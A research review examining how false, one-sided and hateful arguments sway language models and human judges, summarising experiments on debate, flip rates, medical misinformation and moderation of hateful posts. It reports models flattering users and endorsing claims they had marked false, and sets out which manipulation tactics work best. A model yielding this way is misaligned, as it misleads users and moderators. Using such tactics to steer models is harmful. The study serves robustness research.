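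People therefore had a 56-point advantage in one experiment and none in the other. Khan and colleagues had trained their judges, dismissed the weaker ones and given everybody verified quotations. Carro and colleagues gave ordinary participants one conversation about an unfamiliar subject and nothing to check it against. Their setup is closer to the situation of a model given an argument about a topic on which it has little information.

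### What an opponent adds

In debate, unlike consultancy, an opponent has an interest in exposing a false argument. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, model judges were right 54% of the time with consultancy and 76% with debate. By the same formula, this raises the truth advantage from 8 points to 52. As debaters became more persuasive, they also got better at arguing for right answers relative to wrong ones, while the opposite happened in consultancy.

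The comparison fits what Triedman and Shmatikov found on disputed issues, where one dissenting argument could undo most of the effect of a one-sided set of arguments. It also suggests why false one-sided arguments are so effective. Much of what is wrong with a false case is what it leaves out, and a judge given only that case has little basis for detecting the omissions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many human errors in consultancy to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

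An opposing case may help a judge even if the two sides never reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a variant called double consultancy, in which the judge gets a separate case for each answer. It was the strongest alternative to debate in the experiments that introduced it. If that holds generally, much of debate's benefit comes from seeing both cases rather than from rebuttals.

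Debate doesn't reliably make model judges more accurate, however. Kenton and colleagues didn't find it clearly better than having the judge answer alone without the source text. Carro and colleagues got mixed results using models from 2025 as judges. When they gave the judges no initial belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = .068). Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there were few errors to fix and many correct answers that could change to wrong ones. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

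Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss their verdicts, and this produced the closest result to a disadvantage for the truth. In panels without diverse members, minority judges who were right gave up their answers more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs. This happened even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence, so confidence can't explain it. In diverse panels the pattern reversed. A majority exerts pressure apart from the reasons it gives, so the result isn't a pure comparison of arguments, but it does count against the idea that models move toward the truth whenever they exchange reasons.

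### Reluctant advocates

Even when sides are assigned at random, an advantage for the true side may come from the model doing the arguing. A model usually "believes" the true answer, in the sense that it would give that answer if asked, so it may argue for that answer more skilfully than for a false one. The judge would then be responding to a difference in effort or fluency. The title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes this effect.

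Experiments with human listeners provide some direct evidence. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had two OpenAI models argue for assigned answers to science and reasoning questions. The models conceded in 8% of the conversations where the assigned answer was false and in 1 of the 1,467 where it was true. One question about a sourdough starter that doubles every day accounted for nearly half of the concessions. When a model gives up a false answer halfway through, its listener is left with the truth, and the experiment counts this as resistance to a false argument.

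Refusals cause a similar distortion. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran fifteen models through nine published persuasion tests and scored each refusal as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Models refused mostly on the manipulative tasks, so a low score for arguing a false claim may mean that the model was unwilling rather than unable. The tests included some of the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only as persuaders, so they don't show how easily false arguments would persuade those models.

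Arguments written in advance avoid some of this, since the advocate can't concede partway through. Tan and colleagues checked that every appeal supported its target answer, had other models rewrite those that didn't, and edited the last few by hand. Nobody checked whether the corrective and misleading appeals were equally good. A real manipulator has no reason to settle for a half-hearted argument, so tests with reluctant advocates probably make false arguments look weaker than they can be.

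### Where people disagree with people

Experiments on people appear to conflict. Costello and colleagues asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discuss it with a model. When GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points, a difference in size that could be due to chance. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9.

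With newer models, neither raising nor lowering belief in conspiracy theories was consistently easier. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and lowered it by 17.1. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 and lowered it by 25.3, and Grok 4 had nearly equal effects in both directions. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. For belief, the only consistent sign that the truth had an advantage was in the largest changes. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from a conspiracy theory, while 7% moved that far toward one. The advantage was much clearer in what people were willing to share. In the experiment with the newer models, arguing against a theory changed what participants said they would post online far more than arguing for it did.

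Jones and colleagues, in contrast, found that true arguments had some advantage over false ones. Their AI advisers, GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5, argued against whatever the participant had first answered, so people who were wrong heard a correction and people who were right heard a misleading argument. Tan and colleagues used the same design on models. In the trials where an adviser's earlier record couldn't affect the result, the advisers persuaded people 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. The difference fell just short of statistical significance when conversations in which the adviser conceded were excluded.

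Participants had also rated their confidence, so Jones and colleagues could estimate how the truth advantage varied with it, which nobody has done for the flip rates in the table. The estimated advantage was about 1 point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. The increase came from people who were right, whose estimated chance of being won over by a falsehood fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. For people who were wrong, the estimated chance of being won over by the truth fell only from 83% to 77%.

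Confidence alone can't explain this pattern, because equally confident people resisted more when they were right. Presumably they knew something that contradicted the false argument. This also resolves most of the conflict with Costello and colleagues, who chose participants because they were uncertain. Average belief in the first experiment was 55 out of 100 before the conversation, and Jones and colleagues would predict almost no truth advantage for people that unsure.

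The advantage also appeared only in conversation. When participants saw just a message such as "The correct answer is…", a true hint persuaded them 25% of the time and a false one 32%. Under the equivalent treatment, true hints persuaded GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 46 percentage points more often than false ones. One possible reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues picked the right and wrong answers each person was most confident in, so both were about equally hard to change. Another is that a model may have nearly given the correct answer already, which would make a true hint more likely to change its answer.

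If models resemble people, false arguments should move a model least where it knows the subject well, and nearly as much as true ones where it knows nothing about it. The 8-point advantage in consultancy is consistent with this, since those judges had never seen the stories. A model would be especially vulnerable on a question like whether to close Mill Street, because nothing it learned in training contradicts the invented institute's 70% figure. This prediction is based on mostly older models and on human volunteers, and a model with a search tool might do better.

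Costello and colleagues also came close to comparing true and false premises for the same conclusion. In one experiment they told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, whichever side it argued. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. In conversations where it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64% of the ordinary model's effect. The remaining 36% is a rough estimate of how much permission to lie added to the effect, since the instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully. Xu and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and Khan and colleagues all changed the conclusion along with the argument, so their results give no comparable figure for arguments directed at a model.

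## Which properties of a false argument make a model accept it

A type of false argument that persuades a model of one claim can fail to persuade the same model of another. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one copy of GPT-4o try to persuade another that the German writer Eugen Roth had worked in Paris, when the correct answer was Munich. A message that cited scholars and a journal study succeeded, while one that listed many plausible considerations failed. For the claim that the Royal Society of British Artists has Thai as its official language, listing considerations worked better than citing scholars.

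### Evidence, deference and imitation

There are three main explanations for why text in a prompt changes a model's answer. On the evidence account, the model uses a claim in the prompt as information about the world and combines it with what it learned in training. On the deference account, training rewards agreeable answers, so a claim matters mainly because the user made it. On the pattern account, the model is only continuing a text, and a text that has mentioned Paris three times will probably mention it again.

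A model may accept a false claim because it weighs the argument as evidence, because it defers to whoever makes the claim, or because it continues a pattern in the prompt. All three explanations predict that the claim will move the answer toward it, so a changed answer doesn't show which one is right. If the model is weighing evidence, better evidence should have more effect than worse evidence, and the effect should carry over when somebody asks the same question in other words. If it is deferring, the claim should change the answer even without supporting reasons. If it is continuing a pattern, the wording and format of the prompt should matter more than the quality of the argument.

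When Ju and colleagues reworded the question after the persuasion, success rates fell for all four of their models. A model that had taken in "Roth worked in Paris" as information should have given the same answer to both wordings, so the drop is evidence for the pattern account.

The best evidence for deference comes from an experiment in *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025). Five models were asked to write two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. Each model then judged its own statements without seeing which it had written as false. For films, the models judged between 92% and 99% of their statements correctly, excluding those where they answered "I don't know". In a new conversation, a user then named the model's two false scenes as favourites.

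DeepSeek's reasoning model accepted 64.6% of the false film scenes, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 58.7%. GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, Grok 4 accepted 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 accepted very few. Gemini responded to one invented scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots* with "a fantastic choice" and an explanation of why it was so satisfying. Most of the accepted scenes were ones the models had themselves marked as false.

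A viewer's memory of a scene is some evidence that the scene exists, but it is weak evidence if the model has already judged that the scene doesn't exist. Deference explains the result better. So does the pattern account, because praise for the scene is the obvious next turn in a friendly chat about favourite scenes. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* quotes the researchers as saying that models can "internally recognize" a false claim and still go along with it. The experiment showed that the models' answers in one conversation contradicted their answers in another, but it didn't look inside the models. In some cases the later answer may have been correct.

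*When helpfulness backfires* similarly argues that in medicine, too much emphasis on helpfulness can lead a model to comply with a request based on a falsehood.

### A model of prior odds and added weights

The evidence account has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives a particular false answer when the prompt contains no arguments. The prior log-odds of that answer are

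b = ln [ p / (1 − p) ],

and each argument *i* adds a weight *wᵢ*:

log-odds after n arguments = b + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.

An argument's weight for a language model is the size of the shift it causes in the model's answer. For an ideal reasoner, that weight would depend on how much more likely the argument would be to appear if the false answer were true than if it were false.

Suppose that a model gives a false answer about the capital of France with a probability of 0.1%, so *b* is −6.91. About Eugen Roth it is much less sure and answers "Paris" with a probability of 30%, so *b* is −0.85. Each false argument multiplies the odds by four, which is a weight of ln 4, or 1.39. The probability of the false answer is then:

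| False arguments in the prompt | Capital of France | Eugen Roth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 3 | 6% | 96% |
| 5 | 51% | 99.8% |

One argument makes "Paris" the more likely answer about Roth, but it takes five to overturn the well-known fact. The arguments are equally strong in both columns, so the whole difference comes from how likely each answer was before the model was given them.

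This is an idealisation. It assumes that every argument brings something new, whereas five paraphrases of one claim should hardly count as five arguments. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow for diminishing returns by replacing the sum of the weights with γN^(1−α), where *N* is the number of items in the prompt, γ is their strength and α lies between 0 and 1. The answer tips over when

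N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α)).

If γ is 1.39 and α is 0.5, it takes 25 arguments rather than five to produce the false answer about France, but still only one to produce the false answer about Roth.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on example dialogues rather than arguments. They put up to 128 short exchanges in the prompt, in which the assistant answered questions as, for example, a narcissist would, and measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to answer the next question in the same way. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off. Across five such personas, the formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

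The researchers also changed the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from its input before it produces an answer. Adding a fixed list of numbers associated with the persona shifted the log-odds roughly in proportion to the strength of the addition, and this shift added to the one from the examples. So something inside the model seems to behave like a running total. This relation did not hold when the additions were too strong, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini, the additions had no clear effect. The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than single answers.

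Even a very good fit doesn't establish the evidence account, because the examples showed only how this assistant talks and contained no information about the world. A model that merely imitated them could produce the same curve. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) examines this problem by testing whether models accumulate evidence or copy recent text when they have to work out the structure of a graph from their prompts. It uses the same tipping-point formula and adds the assumption that complicated hypotheses have lower prior odds.

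Models also don't handle contrary evidence ideally. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), evidence that conflicted with the correct answer tended to lower models' confidence, but the effect was not statistically significant. If models gave each argument a fixed weight, their confidence would have dropped more consistently.

### Familiar and obscure subjects

There is better support for the role of prior knowledge. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the effect of a piece of text *c* on the answers *a* to a question *q* with a persuasion score:

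ψ = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ].

The score is zero if the text leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows the more they change in any direction. In the invented example, the first false argument scores 0.23 for Eugen Roth, about ninety times its score of 0.0025 for the capital of France. A question's susceptibility is its average score over many texts.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for 122 kinds of fact, each with 50 real and 50 invented people, places or things. They used Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could count how often a name appeared in it. In the model they examined most closely, names that appeared more often had lower susceptibility. The Pythia models are small and old, but few later studies can connect resistance to training data this directly.

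Newer models show a similar pattern. Kelley's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, a University of Arizona announcement, describes a study in *Scientific Reports* (2026) that exposed seven models to repeated false statements. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-R1. The newest came out in January 2025, so the results were already dated on publication. Still, the same pattern in seven models from five developers suggests a general weakness.

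### Relevance and marks of credibility

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested whether models judge conflicting web pages as a person might, by looking for references or a reputable author. It paired contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that led to conflicting answers, and examined which pages' answers the models adopted.

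A page's relevance to the question mattered far more than its style. Adding a line saying that the page was about the question, with no new evidence, made models accept the page's claim substantially more often. Scientific references and a confident tone had a neutral or negative effect. Du and colleagues also found that text mentioning the person or place in the question almost always changed answers more than text that didn't. They found that assertive wording increased the effect, but only on yes/no questions.

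Nobody seems to have repeated the web-page test directly on later models. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' Reddit experiment, in which models as recent as GPT-5.5 preferred replies that shared more words with the original post. This suggests the preference for relevance has lasted. The experiment didn't vary references, so it provides little evidence about their effect, and models with search tools may handle them differently now.

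### Assertion, reasons and emotion

Tan and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of appeals, because their repetition condition, in which the user only asserts an answer, serves as a baseline. The other conditions added a short appeal to the same assertion. These are the flip rates, in percent, when the target answer was wrong, after three messages of the same type:

| Type of appeal | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Seven open models |
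|---|---|---|
| Repetition only | 32.21 | 76.02 |
| Logical | 40.29 | 73.41 |
| Evidence-based | 40.93 | 73.98 |
| Authority (institutions) | 40.21 | 76.00 |
| Experts | 38.29 | 74.57 |
| Positive emotion | 34.14 | 65.79 |
| Negative emotion | 34.71 | 65.85 |

The open models abandoned about three quarters of their correct answers because a user said three times that another option was right. No appeal was more effective than this repetition. The evidence in a false argument therefore explains very little about why these models accept it. Someone who tested only evidence-based appeals, and saw the models abandon 74% of their correct answers, might wrongly credit the evidence.

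In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, logical, evidence-based and authority appeals each had an effect about eight percentage points larger than bare assertion did. The differences among the three are too small to rank them, and the categories overlap, since the paper's example of a logical appeal includes a statistic.

That overlap also makes it hard to isolate the effect of an invented statistic or citation. An evidence-based appeal for a wrong answer has to make up data or misapply real data, but Tan and colleagues didn't test the same appeals without the figures, or compare fabricated figures with genuine ones of equal relevance. Evidence-based appeals gained less than nine points, and they probably should have gained more if precise-looking numbers had a large effect of their own.

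Emotional appeals were the least effective. They added only about two points in the two OpenAI models, and in the open models they worked ten points less well than the assertion alone. Tan and colleagues suggest that models prioritise logical consistency, but this is hard to reconcile with open models switching answers without being given any reason. It seems more likely that the emotional text weakened the effect of the assertion, because a plea to imagine a hopeful future is less relevant to a question on contract law than the sentence "the correct answer is B".

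Ju and colleagues compared eleven psychological strategies on false factual claims. Here are the success rates, rounded to whole percentages, for eight of the strategies and for messages written without any. The GPT-4o column combines the published rates for four subject areas:

| Strategy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Falcon 3 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 44 | 68 | 19 |
| Argument quality | 32 | 41 | 65 | 17 |
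| Argument quantity | 24 | 48 | 70 | 17 |
| Authority | 33 | 42 | 61 | 20 |
| Repetition | 26 | 55 | 73 | 23 |
| Anticipated emotion | 26 | 43 | 69 | 19 |
| Flattery | 21 | 34 | 66 | 7 |
| Fluency | 41 | 53 | 76 | 30 |
| Scarcity | 42 | 46 | 69 | 23 |

Only fluency made false arguments much more successful in all four models. The name comes from a finding that people tend to judge a statement truer when it is easy to process. Repetition helped in three models but hurt in Llama. An instruction to argue well lowered success in every model except Llama. Flattery didn't help in any model, which is evidence against the crudest version of the deference account, that a model agrees with whoever is nicest to it.

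In each of the three open models, the best strategy also depended on whether the claim was about people, geography, culture or everyday life. In GPT-4o, fluency worked best for all four subjects, though by less than a point for everyday life.

Each model wrote the messages that it then received, so these figures reflect both how well it writes persuasive messages and how well it resists them. GPT-4o's 7% for flattery might mean that it resists flattery or that it writes flattery badly. The columns are therefore a poor guide to which model is most easily persuaded. Neither this study nor Tan and colleagues' included a model released after 2024.

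### Experts and bad reasoning in medicine

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger test in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to Science-Based Medicine, they gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical text. Some prompts were neutral questions about whether the text included anything incorrect, and others framed the text with one of ten fallacies. In an appeal to authority, for instance, the prompt included the claim that a senior clinician with over 20 years of experience fully endorsed the recommendation.

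Under neutral prompts, the models accepted 32% of the false claims. Two fallacies raised the rate. According to Medical Brief, it was 34.6% with an appeal to authority and 33.9% with a slippery-slope argument, which warns that one step will lead to disaster. Most other fallacies lowered the rate. Saying that everybody believed the claim lowered it the most, to about one in eight.

Science-Based Medicine calls the first two increases dramatic in one passage and very slight in another. The second description fits the numbers better. An endorsement by an invented doctor added less than three points, and even that difference may instead come from the fallacy prompts wording the question differently.

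The drop after appeals to popularity is larger. Phrases such as "everyone knows" often accompany bad advice, so a model could learn in training to treat them as a warning, which would give them a negative weight in the log-odds model. A model with this habit would be reacting to the phrase rather than checking the claim, so it might also reject sound advice that happened to be popular. The models labelled more than 80% of the fallacious prompts as fallacious, but some also gave that label to up to 62% of the neutral ones.

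Acceptance varied far more with where the false claim appeared than with the fallacies. Models accepted 46% of false recommendations in hospital discharge notes and 9% of false claims from social media. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes this gap to how authoritative the source looks. That may be part of the reason, but the two collections contained different claims. The researchers had inserted new errors into the notes, while the social media claims were real health rumours, which a model may have seen debunked many times. If models have learned to reject familiar rumours, that could produce much of the gap even if the format had no effect. Testing this would require putting the same false claim into both a discharge note and a forum post.

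Acceptance rates varied even more between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the fabricated statements, while the small Gemma 3 4B accepted up to 64%. Models with additional medical training often did worse than general ones, so more knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee resistance to false claims if the training also changes how a model responds to clinical prose.

### Order and length of conversation

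Tan and colleagues found that the first of their three messages had the most effect. This could happen even if all three were equally persuasive, because the first message would change the answers that were easiest to change and leave the harder ones for the second and third. In the open models, bare assertion eventually changed three quarters of correct answers, so the later messages also had few left to change.

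Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern with the question in their paper's title. A user asked twelve models about "the scene with the Hitler reference" in 1,000 films, of which roughly 12% contain one. The models confirmed such a scene in 41% of the films on average. This rose to 53% when the user insisted on an explicit reference, so most of the effect came from the first mention. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a scene in only 9% of the films after both questions. That is below the true share, so it may have denied some real references.

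A proper test of order would keep the arguments the same and swap their positions. Suttle and Lillis do this for the two parties in their court cases. Their test can show whether a party benefits from speaking first or last, but not how to arrange several arguments for one side.

The effect of long conversations on truthfulness also varies by model. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested three models on yes/no questions after conversations of different lengths and kinds, and found effects that did not appear in tests with a single question.

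The Arizona study describes "reverberation", in which some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement as the conversation went on. The simple log-odds model can't produce this pattern, because if every repetition of a falsehood adds a positive weight, the total can only rise and the answer should switch at most once.

The alternation has at least two possible explanations. When two answers are almost equally probable, the randomness in choosing tokens can produce either. Or the model's own denials, which stay in the prompt, may make it less likely to accept the falsehood on the next turn, until the user repeats it again. Measurement can also exaggerate instability. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable of the seven models mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically, and Kelley notes that the researchers couldn't interpret those answers reliably. If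 a model does alternate, its flip rate at the end of the conversation depends partly on the turn at which the researchers chose to stop.

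## How models respond to hateful arguments

An argument that attacks a group makes a claim and expresses contempt. The claim may change a model's answer as any other claim in the prompt would, but the contempt may lead the model to refuse or argue back because of its safety training. If so, the same claim would steer a model more effectively if it were written like a research report, without the insults.

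### Refusing, arguing back and joining in

A refusal can hide how persuasive an argument is. If a model refuses a share *r* of prompts and says "yes" to a share *q* of those it does answer, then

overall share of "yes" = (1 − r) · q.

Suppose a model never refuses the bare question about Mill Street and says "yes" 20% of the time. A neutrally worded argument raises this to 60%. An insulting version leaves *q*, the share of "yes" among the prompts the model answers, at 60% but makes the model refuse half the prompts, so the overall share is only 30%. The argument works as well as before whenever the model answers, but the refusals cut the measured steering from 40 points to 10. If the model argues back instead of refusing, *q* will probably fall, perhaps below the 20% baseline.

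Piot and Parapar (2025), in *Decoding Hate*, observed these reactions by giving seven models more than 26,000 hateful sentences with no task attached. They tested one model, Mistral, both with and without a safety instruction. Some sentences came from CONAN, a collection with relatively few slurs, and the others from a collection called DGHS, where slurs and open insults are more common. A classifier then estimated the share of replies that were hateful themselves, shown here in percent:

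| Model | Less explicit hate (CONAN) | More explicit hate (DGHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68 | 35 |
| Llama 3 | 50 | 34 |
| Mistral | 59 | 43 |
| Mistral with safety instruction | 27 | 18 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini Pro | 5 | 21 |

In six of the eight rows, the less explicit sentences drew more hateful replies. Piot and Parapar think slurs make the hate easier for a model to recognise, while milder wording leads it to follow the flow of the conversation. For Vicuna and Gemini Pro, the more explicit sentences drew more hateful replies. Vicuna seems to have continued in the abusive language it was given, as the pattern account would predict.

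One printed example is a question that contains no slur but presupposes that gay people are ill. The model's reply accepted the premise and explained why gay people supposedly don't want a cure. This is close to what a manipulator would hope for, because the model went along with a false and demeaning claim that it was never asked to agree or disagree with.

Annotators also sorted by hand 1,600 replies to prompts that had drawn a hateful reply from at least one model. The two GPT models argued back in more than 70% of cases. Gemini did so in about 10% and blocked more than 80%. Both reactions avoid hateful output, but a rebuttal could also push the model's answer away from the viewpoint that the hateful text supports, while a block leaves the model neutral.

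These results only indirectly support the idea that open abuse is easier for models to resist. The two collections differ in more than explicitness, the models are several generations old, and the results measure hateful replies rather than changed answers to disputed questions. A direct test would give a model the same claim in abusive and in neutral wording. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a way to make such pairs. GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 openly hateful tweets as insinuation, stereotype or coded language. In a manual check, only 375 of the rewrites preserved both the hateful meaning and the target group, which suggests that it is hard to change the tone of a hateful claim without changing the claim. The pairs were meant for testing hate detectors, but a researcher could also place them before a question to a language model.

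### Arguing that a hateful post is harmless

Huang and colleagues ran the most detailed persuasion experiment on hate, extending the method of Xu and colleagues to six models and three sets of yes/no questions. The BoolQ questions are about general facts, such as whether identical twins can have different genders, and the PubMedQA questions are about findings in medical research. For the third set, the models judge whether each tweet from the Latent Hatred collection contains implicit hatefulness, meaning hate expressed indirectly.

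The researchers kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. This left 420 of 491 questions from BoolQ, 368 of 500 from PubMedQA and 448 of 795 from Latent Hatred. Latent Hatred lost the largest share because even GPT-4o was often unsure whether a post was hateful.

Each conversation began with the question alone. The user then said they believed the wrong answer and argued for it in three more messages, using logic, credentials or emotion, depending on the version. In a fourth version, the user just repeated the claim. GPT-4o wrote the arguments under instructions that allowed it to make up facts. After every message, the researchers ran the same separate check as Xu and colleagues, reading the answer from the probability of its first token.

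In one example, the post is a remark that the alt-right, a far-right movement, seems to be on to something. GPT-4o-mini first answered that the post was hateful. The user argued that its wording was neutral, that "on to something" is an ordinary expression, and that the post lacked the insults and threats found in hateful texts. After the user's last message, the check gave "no".

Robustness is the share of initially correct answers that survived all four messages. These are the baseline scores in percent, averaged over the four kinds of appeal:

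| Model | Facts (BoolQ) | Medicine (PubMedQA) | Hateful posts (Latent Hatred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |

Hate did not have a consistent effect. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B held on to their judgements about hateful posts slightly better than to facts, though for Qwen the difference is within the margin of error. Mistral did far better on the posts. The two largest open models did far worse, with Llama 3.3-70B giving up about 93% of its correct judgements. (An appendix lists higher scores for Qwen 2.5-72B, 71.5% on facts and 21.0% on hateful posts, but the gap between them remains.)

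Huang and colleagues suggest that safety training probably explains the strong scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5-7B. They also suggest that more extensive alignment training, which includes safety training, may have made larger models more agreeable. Both could be true, since a developer can train a model to recognise hate and also to defer to users. But using training to explain both high and low scores requires independent evidence about how each model was trained, which the experiment doesn't provide.

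Many answers changed before the user gave any reason. In a variant that also asked models how confident they were, 62% of the changes (82.5% for Llama 3.2-3B) came right after the opening message, which only states what the user believes. This agrees with what Tan and colleagues found when they repeated a bare assertion. A low robustness score therefore doesn't show that the arguments were convincing.

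### What the scores measure

This experiment tests whether someone can persuade a model that a hateful post isn't hateful. The hate is in the post, and the arguments about it can be civil. The model also sees the post in the baseline question, so comparing its answers before and after persuasion doesn't measure the effect of hateful wording. Such persuasion is a real risk for a company that uses a model to moderate posts, but it differs from the risk of a chatbot adopting a hateful argument's conclusion.

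In all the printed Latent Hatred examples, the user pushes the model to change its answer from "hateful" to "not hateful". The whole set probably does the same. It started from 795 posts, and *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) drew the same number from the same collection, all of which annotators had labelled as implicitly hateful. If so, a model that called every post hateful, whatever the user said, would score 100%. To distinguish good judgement from a fixed habit, the test would also need harmless posts that the user argues are hateful. GPT-4o-mini might keep 88% of its judgements on those posts too, or it might agree at once that they are hateful because its training made that the safer answer.

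The score also leaves out answers that were wrong from the start. If a model recognises 40 of 100 hateful posts and then changes its answer on 20 of those under pressure, its robustness is 50%, although it correctly identifies only 20 of the 100 posts at the end. A model that recognised only the five most blatant posts, and kept its answer on all five, would score 100%.

The main text of the paper gives a different formula, which divides the number of abandoned answers by the total number of questions. By that formula, the model in the example would score 80%, and wrong first answers would directly raise the score. According to an appendix, the published values use only the initially correct answers, and the published counts support this. In the variant with confidence ratings, Llama 3.2-3B kept 231 of 2,704 initially correct answers, or 8.5%, which is consistent with its published scores.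 Dividing by all 4,944 conversations (1,236 questions with four kinds of appeal) would have given about 50%.

The same counts suggest that the six models began with a correct answer in only about 53% to 74% of these conversations. The filter had selected questions on which GPT-4o was confident, whether or not the tested models answered them correctly. Each model's score is therefore based on a different set of questions, and a small difference between two models could come from that alone.

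The model's "no" is also ambiguous. The user asserts that the post is not hateful and asks the model to say yes or no before explaining, so "no" could mean "no, it isn't hateful" or "no, I disagree with you". In the alt-right example, GPT-4o-mini's replies begin with "No" but go on to explain that the post could lend credibility to hateful views, including the reply at the turn where the researchers recorded a changed belief. If those replies stayed in the conversation, the model had written "No" several times just before a question whose wrong answer was also "No". Armstrong's experiments with planted answers showed that a single earlier "yes" or "no" can shift the next answer, in either direction depending on the model.

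BoolQ has the same ambiguity, but its wrong answers include both "yes" and "no", so the effect would partly cancel out there, but not on Latent Hatred. Some of the collapse of Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B on hateful posts could therefore come from the format. Asking the models to choose between "hateful" and "harmless" would show how much.

The labels treated as correct answers are also open to dispute. According to *Latent Hatred* (2021), the paper that introduced the collection, three crowd workers labelled each tweet as openly hateful, implicitly hateful or not hateful, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of tweets. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT disagreed with the label or was uncertain on 159 of the 795 posts. New crowd workers then rated these posts on a scale from −1 (not hateful) to +1 (hateful). Their ratings averaged −0.41 when they saw the post alone, −0.52 when they also saw ChatGPT's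 explanation, and +0.29 when they saw a human annotator's short statement of what the post implied. A sentence of commentary strongly affected people's judgements too. A model that changes its answer about a borderline post may therefore be making an error or responding sensibly to a fair point.

### Politeness, statistics and authority

Huang and colleagues also varied how the user presented the case. GPT-4o rewrote the appeals in a polite tone or with statistics added. In other versions, a note said that the information came from a supervisor, or the standing instructions gave the model low self-esteem. These are the robustness scores on hateful posts, in percent:

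| Model | Baseline | Polite | Statistics | Authority | Low self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 94.5 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 61.1 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 19.6 | 43.1 | 31.3 | 12.0 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.2 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5 | 74.1 | 68.9 | 75.4 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.7 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

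Polite wording made the arguments less effective in all six models, and statistics did so in five. The original arguments were not abusive, so the polite rewrites had no insults to remove and may just have made the arguments more hesitant. For example, "one might perhaps see this text differently" is a weaker assertion than "This text is not hateful". The result therefore may not contradict the idea that a hateful claim becomes more persuasive in civil language.

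The rewriting may also have weakened the appeals. One annotator who checked a sample rated all of it acceptable but found some off-topic emotional appeals and some statistics that contradicted each other. A model with safety training may also defend a hateful post poorly, as reluctant advocates do in other experiments. Polite wording had no such uniform effect on questions of fact. It made GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3-70B slightly easier to persuade, but made the two models with the lowest baseline robustness harder to persuade.

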